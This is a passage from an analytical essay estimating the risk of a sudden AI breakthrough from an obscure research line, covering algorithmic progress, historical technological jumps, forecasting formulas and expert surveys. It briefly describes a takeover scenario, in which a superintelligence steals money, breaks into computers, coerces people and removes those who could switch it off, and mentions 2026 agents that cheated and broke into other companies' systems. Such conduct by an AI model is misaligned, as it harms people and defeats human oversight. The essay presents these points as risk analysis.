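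Most of the gains came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, according to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The main example is the transformer, whose lead over the LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, grew as developers used more computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that DeepSeek's most important innovations also work best at scale, even though DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with much less computation than one of Meta's Llama models. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the Llama model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

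Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research would achieve little without limits on computing power. The pattern is only weak evidence about how much algorithms will improve, and Forethought thinks it could support arguments for or against an intelligence explosion. It counts slightly against Byrnes's scenario, because a person with ten chips in 2017 could have built a transformer but could not have seen what it would do with ten thousand chips.

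*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) draws a different lesson from the same research. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, larger computers, methods for handling long texts, and adjustments to particular hardware.

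As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to illustrate his account and didn't measure them separately.

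If Byrnes is right, AI researchers get close to the best version of a given method fairly soon, and the need for a long series of discoveries would not slow down a new paradigm. He calls this weak evidence, and says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained an LLM.

His estimate may be too low. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the first version of the essay, argues that reinforcement learning and other later training should count as gains in efficiency, because they let a small model match a much larger one that lacks them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, includes this later training and finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. But a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* points out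 that this result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for poor efficiency with enormous computation. The reader expects that excluding them would give a result close to earlier estimates of about threefold a year.

Even if, as Byrnes believes, the core of LLMs hardly changed, they took five years to get from the first models to GPT-4. He attributes the delay to building data centres and training experts, and he thinks a brain-like AI would need neither. So the history of LLMs supports a sudden jump only if the new paradigm can do without large computers, and he offers the least public evidence for that claim.

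### Would LLMs or large companies find it first?

LLM agents may be doing most AI research by the time anyone discovers a better algorithm. They could read every obscure paper, test thousands of ideas and take up whatever worked. Byrnes disagrees with this prediction, but says it wouldn't matter much to him if it were right, because the world would be just as dangerous afterward, whoever made the discovery.

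If a large company's agents made the discovery, the jump might be less hidden, because the company would have security staff, outside reviewers and at least some government attention. It might also be even faster, because the company could immediately give the new system more chips than any small group has.

The evidence on what LLM agents can discover is mixed. They failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of their central ideas. Byrnes gave a deeper reason for doubt in an early 2026 interview. He doesn't think millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would build up science and technology as humans did. He argued that an LLM can work with a new idea in its notes but can't absorb it into its weights and keep building on it.

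This claim is more modest than it may sound. Byrnes said in the interview that he used to predict LLMs would plateau, but now thinks "plateau" was the wrong word because they may keep improving in some ways and never catch up in others. He conceded that their progress would probably have surprised him if he had made a firm guess. He thought they were good at imitating what people do in minutes or perhaps hours, and much worse at what takes days or weeks. Within the year, the best models were finishing software tasks that take a person about a working week. This progress has not refuted his thought experiment, but that is partly because no one can run it.

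Large companies could also miss the new method for commercial reasons. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation because he thinks AI has to learn continuously from what it encounters. He says that such basic research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Byrnes compares LLMs to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. An airliner company would see no reason to develop a heat shield, even though a spacecraft needs one. A company that judges every idea by whether it improves an LLM may likewise reject ideas that a better method would need.

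Cheap AI researchers would make this kind of mistake less likely, because a company can afford to test strange ideas when each test costs a few hundred dollars. So unless LLMs stop improving soon, an unknown group will probably become less likely to make the discovery alone as the 2030s go on. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive "probably" between 2030 and 2050, and much of that range falls when LLM agents will be far better than they are now.

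### Why Byrnes expects it to be less safe

Byrnes thinks LLMs are mostly pleasant because they learn mainly by imitating people. A brain-like AI would instead use reinforcement learning and planning to choose actions for their expected results. It would be kind only if the results it sought included people's welfare. Otherwise, instrumental convergence would give it a reason to remove anyone who could switch it off.

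Developers already use reinforcement learning on LLMs, and the agents that cheated and broke into other companies' computers in 2026 suggest that even this has side effects. Byrnes believes reinforcement learning has added fairly little so far. He cites a paper in which the original model could usually also find the trained model's answers if given about a thousand tries. That fits his fear that systems that learn mainly by reinforcement learning would be much worse.

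Humans complicate Byrnes's argument, since he thinks people learn by reinforcement and planning, yet most of them care about others. He accepts this and has spent years studying the innate drives that may explain it. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to write such drives into an AI, and that a group in a hurry wouldn't wait to find out. He also expects ordinary safety tests to be less useful, because an AI that keeps learning may not understand something during the test but work it out a week later.

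A superintelligence that began on a few chips would still have to gain power over humanity. Byrnes thinks it could steal money, break into most of the world's computers, and persuade, pay or threaten people to help it. He says it could also rebuild after a collapse, starting with a solar-powered chip and a remote-controlled robot. A commenter objects, much as RAND did, that the machines would break down within weeks or months without human industry. This objection is much stronger against a quick extinction than against a takeover.

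### Who would notice?

Governments that want to monitor AI usually start with large data centres. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Byrnes's hypothetical system would take one five-hundredth as many. He estimates that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train one once the method was known, and he considers it nearly hopeless to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code.

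He doesn't expect a product to reveal the secret either. A group that needs few chips has little need for early revenue, and its engineers could spend their time improving the system instead of preparing it for customers. He thinks that shortly before the jump, the field will probably resemble probabilistic programming today, which has a few uses and some enthusiasts but which most people ignore.

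Public concern about LLMs might help such a group. Byrnes says many researchers who want to replace LLMs describe their work as more controllable, robust or interpretable. He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that campaigners who want to stop LLMs could end up supporting something more dangerous.

The companies trying to replace LLMs are fairly easy to watch from a distance, because journalists report their funding and hiring, and some of their researchers publish. Their plans are harder to see. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that AMI Labs and World Labs disclose little about their products, apparently to avoid attracting competitors. But young companies commonly keep quiet about their products, so this secrecy doesn't mean they have a breakthrough to hide.

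How visible a breakthrough would be therefore depends mostly on how much computing power the first impressive version needs. If Greenblatt is right, somebody would have to rent a large cluster, and investors, cloud companies and perhaps governments would know. If Byrnes is right, a regulator who counted only chips would miss the best warning, which might be a seemingly minor scientific result, such as a small program that learned a language or how to use an unfamiliar machine from about as much experience as a child needs.

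## How much weight should a sudden breakthrough get?

Nobody can yet test whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right about the next paradigm. But the history of sudden jumps in other technologies gives a starting estimate, which evidence about AI can raise or lower.

### How often does technology jump?

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused a jump in progress, using its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and outsiders' suggestions. For each invention, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered historical data. They then extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new level had been reached. For example, if a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached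 800 five years later, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it came 95 years early.

The researchers studied 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Only ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the development of nuclear weapons.

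Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a useful check, covers 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. It includes a guess that about four, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and even this may be too high.

To apply such figures to AI, we have to decide whether to measure the chance of a jump per year or per amount of progress. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, which comes to about 1.3% over thirteen years. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of the average trend's total progress. If AI makes as much progress in thirteen years as other technologies made in centuries, the 14% is the better guide. It is then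 a rough estimate of the chance that a given stretch of progress, such as the one from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, happens in a single jump.

Even a very large jump may not matter much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Grace found that features of products, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Many people are working hard to improve AI's general ability, so it should advance more smoothly than ship size.

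High-temperature superconductors are a better precedent for Byrnes's argument. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (roughly −243°C). In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unlikely material, superconducted near that limit, and a year later a similar ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. The record temperature then rose about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace noticed that sharp changes in the rate of progress often accompany jumps, so more fast progress might well follow a jump in AI.

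AI Impacts has also considered AGI directly. It called the default chance of a large jump "quite low" and found the arguments for treating AGI as an exception unconvincing, though it did not rule them out.

### Nuclear weapons and AlexNet

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half to roughly twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress.

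Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the sudden jump in explosive power to physics. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so inventors could not start with a weak version. A commenter objected that engineers can make very small nuclear weapons, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of ten tonnes of TNT. But engineers built the Davy Crockett after they had mastered larger bombs, and it was still far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

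Nuclear weapons may have brought no jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same explosive energy from a nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946, or $111,000 including development. This is weak evidence for the suggestion in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most. It is only mildly reassuring about AI, because an expensive superintelligence could still be dangerous.

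The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a sudden breakthrough by a small group. Even physicists generally thought it impossible until a few years before it was built, but most came to consider it plausible from about 1939. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build it. The public was surprised in 1945 because the government had kept this huge project secret.

People sometimes use nuclear physics to make a different point about AI. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky compares one AI system that starts to improve itself to a pile of nuclear fuel that goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add more. The history of explosives is no evidence for or against this analogy.

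AlexNet is a better precedent for a small group surprising a whole field. ImageNet was an annual image-labelling competition based on a collection that Fei-Fei Li had assembled. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet, everyone was working on completely different paradigms with tiny amounts of data. Some people in the field stayed unconvinced for years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls dropping out of an AI doctorate in 2016 because deep learning seemed like a fad.

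Yet AlexNet's jump in performance was small. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that it came three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one measures errors, and that trend was only two years long. ChatGPT came a decade after AlexNet. Byrnes's scenario needs a single breakthrough that overturns the field's favourite method, as a university team did with AlexNet, and also leaps past everything before it, as the bomb did.

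### The chance of another advance

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how soon another major advance might come. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he argues that even someone who thinks LLMs will never become AGI shouldn't assume that AGI is far away. He lists the main steps towards modern LLMs and applies "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If T years have passed since the last advance, then:

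chance of another within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

The formula assumes that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years only if that fraction is at least T ÷ (T + t). The chance of this is 1 − T ÷ (T + t), which equals t ÷ (T + t).

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the formula gives a 25% chance (3 ÷ 12) of an equally important advance within three years, and about a 59% chance (13 ÷ 22) by the end of 2039. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance by the end of 2039 is about 45% (13 ÷ 29). The estimate depends heavily on which past advance is used for comparison.

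| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance within 3 years | Chance by end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network), 1967 | 59 | 5% | 18% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 45% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 59% |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 87% |

The results range from 18% to 87%, and the formula doesn't determine which advance the next paradigm would have to match. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong at LLMs. That is sensible, but the list contains only steps that led to LLMs. Advances are also hard to recognise when they happen. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, so the transformer's successor might already exist in a 2024 paper that hardly anyone has read.

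According to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2008), the astrophysicist Richard Gott thought of a version of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969. He gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. This is weak evidence for the rule, since a prediction with even odds comes true half the time anyway. The paper argues that the two usual derivations are flawed and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. For example, the rule would give a healthy one-year-old a 50% chance of dying within a year, because it ignores everything we know about children.

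Alexander accepts part of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", such as finding a geyser and knowing only when it last erupted. We know more than that about AI research. Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts, because he thinks the growing number of researchers and AI's help will outweigh the difficulty of finding further advances.

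*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes another method, which uses the number of past advances. If we count deep learning and the transformer as two advances in the 59 years since 1967, the chance of another by the end of 2039 is 1 − (59 ÷ 72)², or about 33%. A probability anywhere from a third to two thirds therefore seems defensible.

The 59% figure is only the probability of an advance. The transformer was an advance of the relevant size, and it led to years of gradual improvement. Most of the argument for sudden superintelligence, let alone catastrophe, concerns what happens after such an advance.

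### From an advance to a catastrophe

For an obscure research line to cause an existential catastrophe before 2040, a new paradigm has to arrive, come from outside the leading laboratories, and jump quickly to superintelligence, and catastrophe has to follow. As with Dung's premises, we can multiply the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The two columns below are illustrations, not published forecasts.

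| Step | Sceptical illustration | Worried illustration | Worried ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm arrives by the end of 2039 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| It comes from outside the leading laboratories | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| It jumps quickly to superintelligence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Existential catastrophe follows | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| **All four** | **0.6%** | **32%** | **54** |

The final results differ by a factor of 54, even though the sceptic considers a new paradigm slightly more likely. Nearly all the disagreement is about where the paradigm comes from and how fast it improves. If the sceptic accepted only the worried figure for a quick jump, the sceptic's result would rise from 0.6% to 5.4%. Also accepting the worried figure for an outside origin would raise it to about 22%.

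The 0.6 for arrival is close to Alexander's result for the transformer. The 0.5 fits Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050, since about half of it falls before 2040.

Astral Codex Ten supports the sceptic on where a new paradigm would come from. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to keep scaling LLMs while that works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few confused months trying new ideas they already have, then scale whichever one succeeds. They also have the chips to train it at once, whereas the chips for the transformer still had to be built. The transformer came from Google. So someone who uses Alexander's formula to argue for a high chance of a new paradigm should, to be consistent, lower the chance that it comes from a basement. A worried reader can answer that AlexNet came from a university, and that a method which needs few chips gives the laboratories less of an advantage.

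The answer also depends on which laboratories count as leading. If Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs count as outsiders, 0.2 looks too low, though neither company is obscure.

On speed, the 14% from Grace's study is close to the sceptic's 0.1. Alexander's list gives another rough estimate. None of its six steps led to sudden superintelligence. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting an event from past trials, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, giving 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* warns that the rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events, because it starts by giving them a 50% chance. Byrnes would reply that all six steps belong to a line of research that lacks the algorithm he has in mind, so their record is weak evidence about it. If he is right about that algorithm, the base rate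 hardly matters and 0.9 is reasonable.

The sceptic already puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5, since a sudden superintelligence from an unprepared group would be dangerous even on a fairly optimistic view. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes gives an overall probability of doom of 90%, which is not an estimate for this step alone.

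The sceptical column implies a lower probability than Greenblatt's view. The probabilities of its first three steps multiply to 1.2%, while Greenblatt gives about 3% to an even narrower basement scenario, though without a 2040 deadline.

If we leave out the question of where the paradigm originates, we get the risk from a sudden jump anywhere, including inside OpenAI or Anthropic. With the other figures unchanged, that risk is 3% for the sceptic and about 41% for the worried reader. Someone can therefore think a basement breakthrough very unlikely and still take sudden jumps seriously.

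### What if the argument itself is wrong?

A reader may find the sceptical column more convincing but still suspect that the reasoning behind it has missed something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. An argument can only tell us the probability of X if A is true, so the full probability is:

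P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

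The main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put one such risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it calculated. The safety case did have a gap, which nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The repaired argument gave an even lower risk, so a flaw in a reassuring argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

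*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, which mostly measures confidence in the physics.

The correction usually matters much less for moderate probabilities. Ord and colleagues say it might change 10% to 10.001%. But that small change assumes a fairly reliable argument, and nobody should be 99.9% sure of an argument about an AI paradigm that doesn't exist yet. The next table shows the correction when we trust the argument much less, using an invented figure of 5% for the risk if the argument is unsound.

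| Chance that the argument is sound | Sceptical argument | Worried argument |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 27% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 19% |

Doubt raises the low estimate and lowers the high one, but this result depends heavily on the 5%. If the risk were only 0.1% when the sceptical argument failed, doubt would lower the sceptic's estimate too. Almost any alternative to a one-in-a-billion estimate is higher, so doubt nearly always raises it. That isn't true of a 0.6% estimate, so anyone who says "but you might be wrong" has to explain why the error would mean a higher risk.

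Byrnes's theory is one such explanation. A reader who gives 90% weight to the sceptical column and 10% to the worried one should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 32%, or about 3.7%. Most of that comes from the worried column, even though the reader thinks it is probably wrong. A few per cent seems easier to defend than either 0.6% or 32%, since the base rates support the sceptical view but can't rule out an algorithm unlike anything in the sample.

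### Could any imagined danger get weight this way?

Anyone can invent a disaster and insist that it has a 1% chance of happening. Ten such disasters would add up to a risk of about 10%, and enough of them would make the future look hopeless. Philosophers discuss a version of this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger makes a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance that it is real seems to justify handing over your wallet.

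Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply their argument to itself. In the one-in-a-billion case, a 90% chance that their method is wrong would still leave the estimate at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

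*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. This argument works for AI risk as a whole. It is not enough for an obscure breakthrough, because the size of the probability is in dispute and someone's claim that it is high is not sufficient reason to believe it.

Byrnes's danger is still better supported than the pencil's. The brain proves that a much more efficient learner is possible, several well-funded companies want to build one, and his argument has steps that a critic can dispute. A general claim about unknown dangers has none of this support and shouldn't get an extra percentage of its own. But the pencil reply has some force here, because a new paradigm might be safer than LLMs, as many of the people working on one believe. A campaign against all research into alternatives could then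 increase the risk.

Another objection, from a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is that believers should compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of doom and show why the same blind spots don't apply. The request is fair, and the comparison is a good reason to distrust the three figures of 0.8 or more in the worried column. But it can't justify a figure of zero, because nobody would have survived to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction.

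### What should a reader do at 0.6%, or at 32%?

Even 0.6% is high by the usual standards of public safety. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, and governments spend large sums assessing that risk. A 0.6% risk over thirteen years is more than 400,000 times the asteroid risk over the same period.

A 0.6% risk justifies spending a modest amount to prepare for an obscure breakthrough while keeping most safety work on LLMs. A government could pay a few dozen specialists to read about unusual learning algorithms, repeat the surprising experiments, and study how to give brain-like AI safe motives. This work would be cheap, and much of it would be useful even if the breakthrough came from a large company. It would not make sense to give up a career or stop saving for retirement because of this risk.

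At 32%, a sudden breakthrough could easily be the greatest danger humanity faces before 2040, and a safety policy built around large data centres would miss it. Research on brain-like AI would be urgent and would deserve at least as much money as research on LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wants people to work out alignment and testing methods while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. He expects that once such an AI is good enough to help with alignment research, it will find inventing superintelligence much easier than solving alignment. He thinks that even a group that was well ahead and kept its algorithm secret could slow the transition by months at best.

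The case for some actions depends less on the exact risk estimate. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a government can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change the odds. A programme that halved a 0.6% risk would remove 0.3 percentage points. If the risk were 32%, a programme would do about as much good by reducing it by only a hundredth. The value of a measure therefore also depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

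Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for unlikely but very serious scenarios, deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan, and building monitoring that can detect a break in a trend. Their suggested triggers include AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are good triggers for LLMs, but a small program that learned a language as efficiently as a child might not set off either one. Someone whose estimate is 0.6% should add a trigger for such a program and be ready to move quickly towards the policies that suit an estimate of 32%. Someone whose estimate is already 32% can't safely wait for that trigger, because Byrnes thinks the remaining time might be anything from two years to almost none.

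## What probabilities have been given, and how far can they be trusted?

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming slow AI progress until 2030, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave it 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The Institute didn't ask about 2040 or about existential catastrophe, so these forecasts, like nearly all the others, need some conversion to estimate existential risk by 2040.

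### What "slow" and "rapid" mean

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenarios. In the slow one, AI at the end of 2030 is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. Household robots can make coffee, but only in a consistent environment and with occasional human help. In the rapid scenario, AI can beat the best human minds. No freelance software engineer can compete with it, it finishes years of research in months or days, and its robots can repair the plumbing in any home in the world. A moderate scenario lies between the two, but the Institute's summary gives no catastrophe figures for it.

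AI has already surpassed much of the slow scenario. This year it produced new proofs that solved very difficult mathematical problems, and the best models now complete week-long software tasks about half the time. Robots are much further behind, and the rapid scenario requires such capable robots that it may not happen by 2030. The risk therefore probably lies between the panel's two sets of figures.

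To get a single figure, a reader would have to decide how likely each scenario is. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these shares as the probabilities that the average expert gave each scenario. The two can differ widely. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the Institute corrected its wording. The post also argued that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. Later progress in software and mathematics has weakened that objection, though it may still prove right about robots.

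### From 2030 and 2050 to 2040

The simplest way to estimate the risk by 2040 is to assume that the yearly risk, h, stays constant after 2030. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe until 2050 is then the chance of avoiding one until 2030, multiplied by (1 − h)²⁰. For rapid progress:

0.95 = 0.99 × (1 − h)²⁰

This gives a yearly risk of about 0.21%. By the end of 2039, after nine such years, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.0021)⁹, or just under 3%. The same calculation for slow progress gives about 0.5%.

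The rapid forecasts fit a constant rate fairly well. They imply a yearly risk of about 0.22% between the survey and the end of 2030, 0.21% from then until 2050, and half that for the rest of the century. If most of the danger came soon after AI overtook people, the total risk by 2040 would be closer to 5%. A consistent forecaster couldn't go higher than that, since any catastrophe before 2040 also counts towards the risk by 2050.

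It is tempting to average the two results, perhaps giving each a weight of one half. That would be correct for one person's beliefs, but it can go badly wrong with medians, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
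| B | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| C | 4% | 40% | 80% | 32.8% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 50% | 1.4% |

Combining the first three medians gives an overall risk of 3%, more than twice the median of the three overall risks. The mean of those overall risks is nearly 12%, almost entirely because of C's estimate. The median would be the same if C's overall risk were only 2%, while one very worried person can greatly raise a mean. We can't tell from either figure whether C knows something the others don't.

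### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's earlier forecasts, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, are useful mainly as history because the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release. It did, however, have separate questions about extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000. The 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The 2022 medians below are from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute.

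| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters 2022, global catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts 2022, global catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts 2022, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts 2026, global catastrophe if slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts 2026, global catastrophe if rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

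If the yearly risk is constant after 2030, the AI experts' forecast implies about a 0.5% chance of extinction by the end of 2039, and the superforecasters' forecast about 0.01%. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of this gap. In a follow-up survey on the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, the experts' median was still higher, at 6% compared with the superforecasters' 1%.

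Some forecasters thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to put resources into hunting down millions of people in remote places. This agrees with much of what RAND found, and it explains why their forecasts for extinction were so much lower than those for catastrophe. For 2050, the superforecasters' extinction figure was about 4% of their catastrophe figure, and the AI experts' was 22%. Applying those ratios to the 3% for rapid progress by 2040 gives an extinction risk of 0.1% to 0.7%. The calculation is crude, again because it combines medians, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death, which neither question covered.

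The experts' 2026 forecasts that assume rapid progress are close to what AI experts forecast in 2022 without that assumption. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that experts have become less worried. The tournament's figures come from about 30 AI experts. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 in 2025, of whom about 40% were computer scientists, 35% worked on policy, and the rest came from industry and economics.

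### More worried groups

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. If that risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the probability by the end of 2039 would be about 5%. But the group's median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, so many presumably expect much of the danger before 2040.

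These people have thought about the subject far more than most, but they chose to work on it because they were worried. Someone who studied the arguments in 2015 and found them weak would probably not have been at the summit. They also didn't all mean the same thing by "disempowerment". One put the chance of extinction below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

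The largest survey of AI researchers avoids most of this selection because it went to people who had published at leading conferences. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This outcome is close to an existential catastrophe, but the question had no deadline. A researcher who expected the catastrophe in 2300 could have answered 70%, so these figures can't be converted to probabilities by 2040 without guessing what timescale the researchers had in mind. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10%, but this isn't independent evidence because the models were probably trained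 on the same arguments and polls.

Famous individuals disagree even more. For the probability of doom, Axios lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, while LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios gives no time frame for any of these estimates, so they can't be converted to probabilities by 2040 either.

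### A much smaller "catastrophe"

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (June 2026) reported on a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning, and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. They judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put all 24 above 5% even with cost-effective measures to reduce the risks.

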